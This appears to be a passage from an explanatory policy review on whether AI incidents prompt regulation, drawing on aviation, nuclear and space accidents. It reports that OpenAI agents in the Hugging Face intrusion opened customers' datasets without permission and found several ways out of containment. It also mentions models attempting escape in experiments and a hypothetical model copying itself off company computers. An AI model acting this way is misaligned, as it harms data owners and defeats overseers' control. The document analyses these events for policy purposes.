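Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, doubt that a clear warning will come. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any survivable disaster would probably involve a much weaker system. Companies could then blame something other than the pursuit of more powerful AI. For example, if a terrorist used a chatbot to make a biological weapon, companies might argue that the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

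The supplement also argues that societies respond badly to shocks. Its main example is COVID-19, which did not lead to a ban on experiments that make viruses more dangerous, even though many people suspected a laboratory accident. The example is weaker now, because the United States stopped federal funding for such research in 2026. But that decision came more than six years after the pandemic began, and it does not bind other countries.

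Rivalry can also turn a warning into a reason to go faster. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. It hurt nobody, but Americans took it as a warning and responded by racing the Soviets. Within a year, Congress had passed a law to spend heavily on education in science and other subjects.

The Hugging Face intrusion could draw a similar response. The company used a Chinese model to analyse the attack because the safeguards on leading American models hindered the work, according to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. Someone could conclude that defenders need more capable AI with fewer restrictions. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, also argued that existing cybersecurity laws were probably enough, according to Bolt's *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (2026).

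Yudkowsky and Soares, though sceptical about warnings, argue that a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence if officials had already prepared one. They point out that some American officials wanted to overthrow Iraq's government before September 11, 2001, and used the attacks to do it, although Iraq had little to do with them. They agree with Kingdon that it helps to have a remedy ready.

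### Whether AI differs from older technologies

Part of the disagreement is about whether lessons from aircraft and reactors apply to AI at all. One objection is that the developer holds most of the evidence. Hugging Face could see what the intruders did on its systems, but it announced the breach before it knew whose agents they were. Older industries had the same problem. United Airlines, for example, did not share its near-miss at Dulles outside the company. Governments responded by giving accident investigators the power to demand records, and they could do the same for AI.

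Records may not show who was responsible for an incident. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that it can be unclear whether to attribute it to an AI system or to the system's user, owner or manufacturer. The paper cites a count of 370 AI incidents in 2025, of which 211 (57%) involved malicious people. In those cases, the obvious response is to punish the user, which does not change the developer's practices.

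Developers can also dismiss a failure in a test as artificial. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that people dismissed models' attempts to escape because the experiments were contrived. Hobbhahn answers that objection in the Hugging Face case by arguing that nobody intended the attack, no human took part, and it did real harm outside the test.

Others think the incident shows only carelessness. OpenAI had told the model to attack, although not to attack Hugging Face. Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a German media lab, told Straight Arrow that saying the AI went "rogue" shifts blame from the company to the model. *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026) argues that the agents were not hacking but simply lacked proper restrictions. It is hard to accept that they were not hacking, because they opened customers' datasets without permission. The claim that they lacked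 proper restrictions is compatible with regulation. If a company cannot contain a model that it has told to hack, regulators have a reason to set containment rules without deciding whether the model "went rogue".

The objection about hidden symptoms is harder to answer. After a fire killed three astronauts in the Apollo 1 capsule in 1967, NASA concluded that a wiring fault had probably started the fire and that the pure-oxygen atmosphere had made it worse, and it redesigned the spacecraft. Yudkowsky and Soares write that when a chatbot misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without learning what caused it. The behaviour may then return in circumstances that nobody has tested.

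Regulators have sometimes acted without knowing the cause of a problem, as when the FAA required a steel enclosure around the Boeing 787's batteries. Closed test environments serve a similar purpose for AI. But containment is a weaker substitute for understanding the cause in AI than it was for the 787, because AI agents can search for ways out, and OpenAI's agents found several.

There is also no agreed way to calculate how close an AI event came to disaster. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) suggests borrowing from other fields. European financial rules, for example, set numerical thresholds for reporting computer failures and group incidents with the same cause. If a rule required a report once 1,000 customers were affected, ten incidents that each affected 150 would not have to be reported individually. But if they shared a cause, they would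 be counted as affecting 1,500 customers and would have to be reported.

That method measures harm that has already happened, whereas the NRC's method estimates the chance of something worse. Still, the fire rules that followed Browns Ferry show that regulators can act on an obvious weakness without a numerical estimate. The lack of a method matters more for ambiguous events. Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026), gives the example of a model that copies itself out of a company's computers but fails to improve itself.

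Finally, AI may change faster than governments can write rules. Hatz lists this among the common criticisms of the nuclear comparison, along with private control of the technology and the difficulty of checking software. She replies that a comparison can still show which policies are likely to fail. Some of the works she reviewed suggest monitoring computer chips, which are easier to track than software.

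Speed is a bigger problem for detailed technical standards than for broadly worded duties, such as those in the 1991 law that the FCC applied to AI voices. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would each file plans in advance, describing how they would respond to particular events and with what resources. Companies might also post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act. Such plans could save time in a crisis, but only for the kinds of event that people had anticipated.

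### Whether AI companies are getting used to danger

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply Diane Vaughan's idea to AI companies. They compare them with the organisations behind Challenger, Three Mile Island and the two 737 MAX crashes, and identify four shared mechanisms:

- **Production pressure:** competition makes safety work look like an obstacle, so people who want to delay a release have to prove that it is dangerous.
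- **False assurance from success:** each model that a company releases without a catastrophe makes the next release easier to approve.
- **Structural secrecy:** safety teams and product teams work separately, so warnings may not reach the people who decide.
- **Weak independent oversight:** companies write, carry out and enforce many of their own safety tests, much as Boeing employees did safety work on the FAA's behalf.

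If this is right, a near-miss could make a company more confident. New rules alone would not help much, since people can follow every procedure while the standard slips. Barkett and colleagues therefore recommend safety teams that product managers cannot overrule, outside investigators modelled on the NTSB, and confidential reporting like NASA's. They also want companies to produce fresh evidence that each new model is safe instead of relying on earlier models' records.

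They concede that their evidence is also consistent with companies that are learning. A developer that rewrites its safety policy may be lowering its standards or correcting a mistake. They chose their three cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, so all three ended in serious accidents. The comparison leaves out organisations that had the same four features but no accident. AI companies also discuss their own risks far more openly than NASA or Boeing did. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 count somewhat against the theory too, since NASA's formal constraint never stopped a shuttle launch.

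Barkett and colleagues propose a test in which researchers would collect every version of the companies' safety policies and note what happened before each change. Loosening standards after a competitor's release would suggest normalization, while changing them in response to new safety findings would suggest learning. Anthropic's policy is one to watch because, as Mengesha notes, it allows for weaker safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold without them.

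### Publicising small events or waiting for a large one

People who want stronger rules also disagree about tactics. Some would publicise every minor incident, so that the public and officials already understand the danger when something worse happens. Others fear that constant alarms will make people stop listening. Mengesha warns that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax standards, while missed warnings let harm build up unnoticed.

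To illustrate the trade-off, suppose that companies record 200 incidents in a year, ten of which reveal a serious weakness. If campaigners publicise all 200, only 5% of their warnings will concern a serious weakness. If they publicise only the 20 that look worst, they might catch six of the ten. That would raise the share to 30% but leave four serious weaknesses unmentioned.

It is uncertain how quickly people tire of warnings. A false alarm over one hurricane in 1996 had little influence on whether South Carolinians evacuated for the next. But people have something specific to do when they get a hurricane warning, which isn't true of most AI incidents. Yudkowsky and Soares expect repeated escape attempts to stop being news as models slowly get better at them.

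Waiting for a large incident before acting has its own dangers. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* argues that a period without incidents is only weak evidence that more powerful systems would be safe. Barkett and colleagues warn that a big enough AI failure might leave no chance to recover, or might be too hard to understand for anyone to learn from it.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things, because an incident can be recorded without being publicised. NASA, for example, issues alerts about only a small share of the aviation reports it receives. A similar body for AI could record minor incidents and look for patterns without alarming anyone. It would have to be independent of the developers, since a company that chose which of its own incidents to announce would have a reason to leave out the worst.
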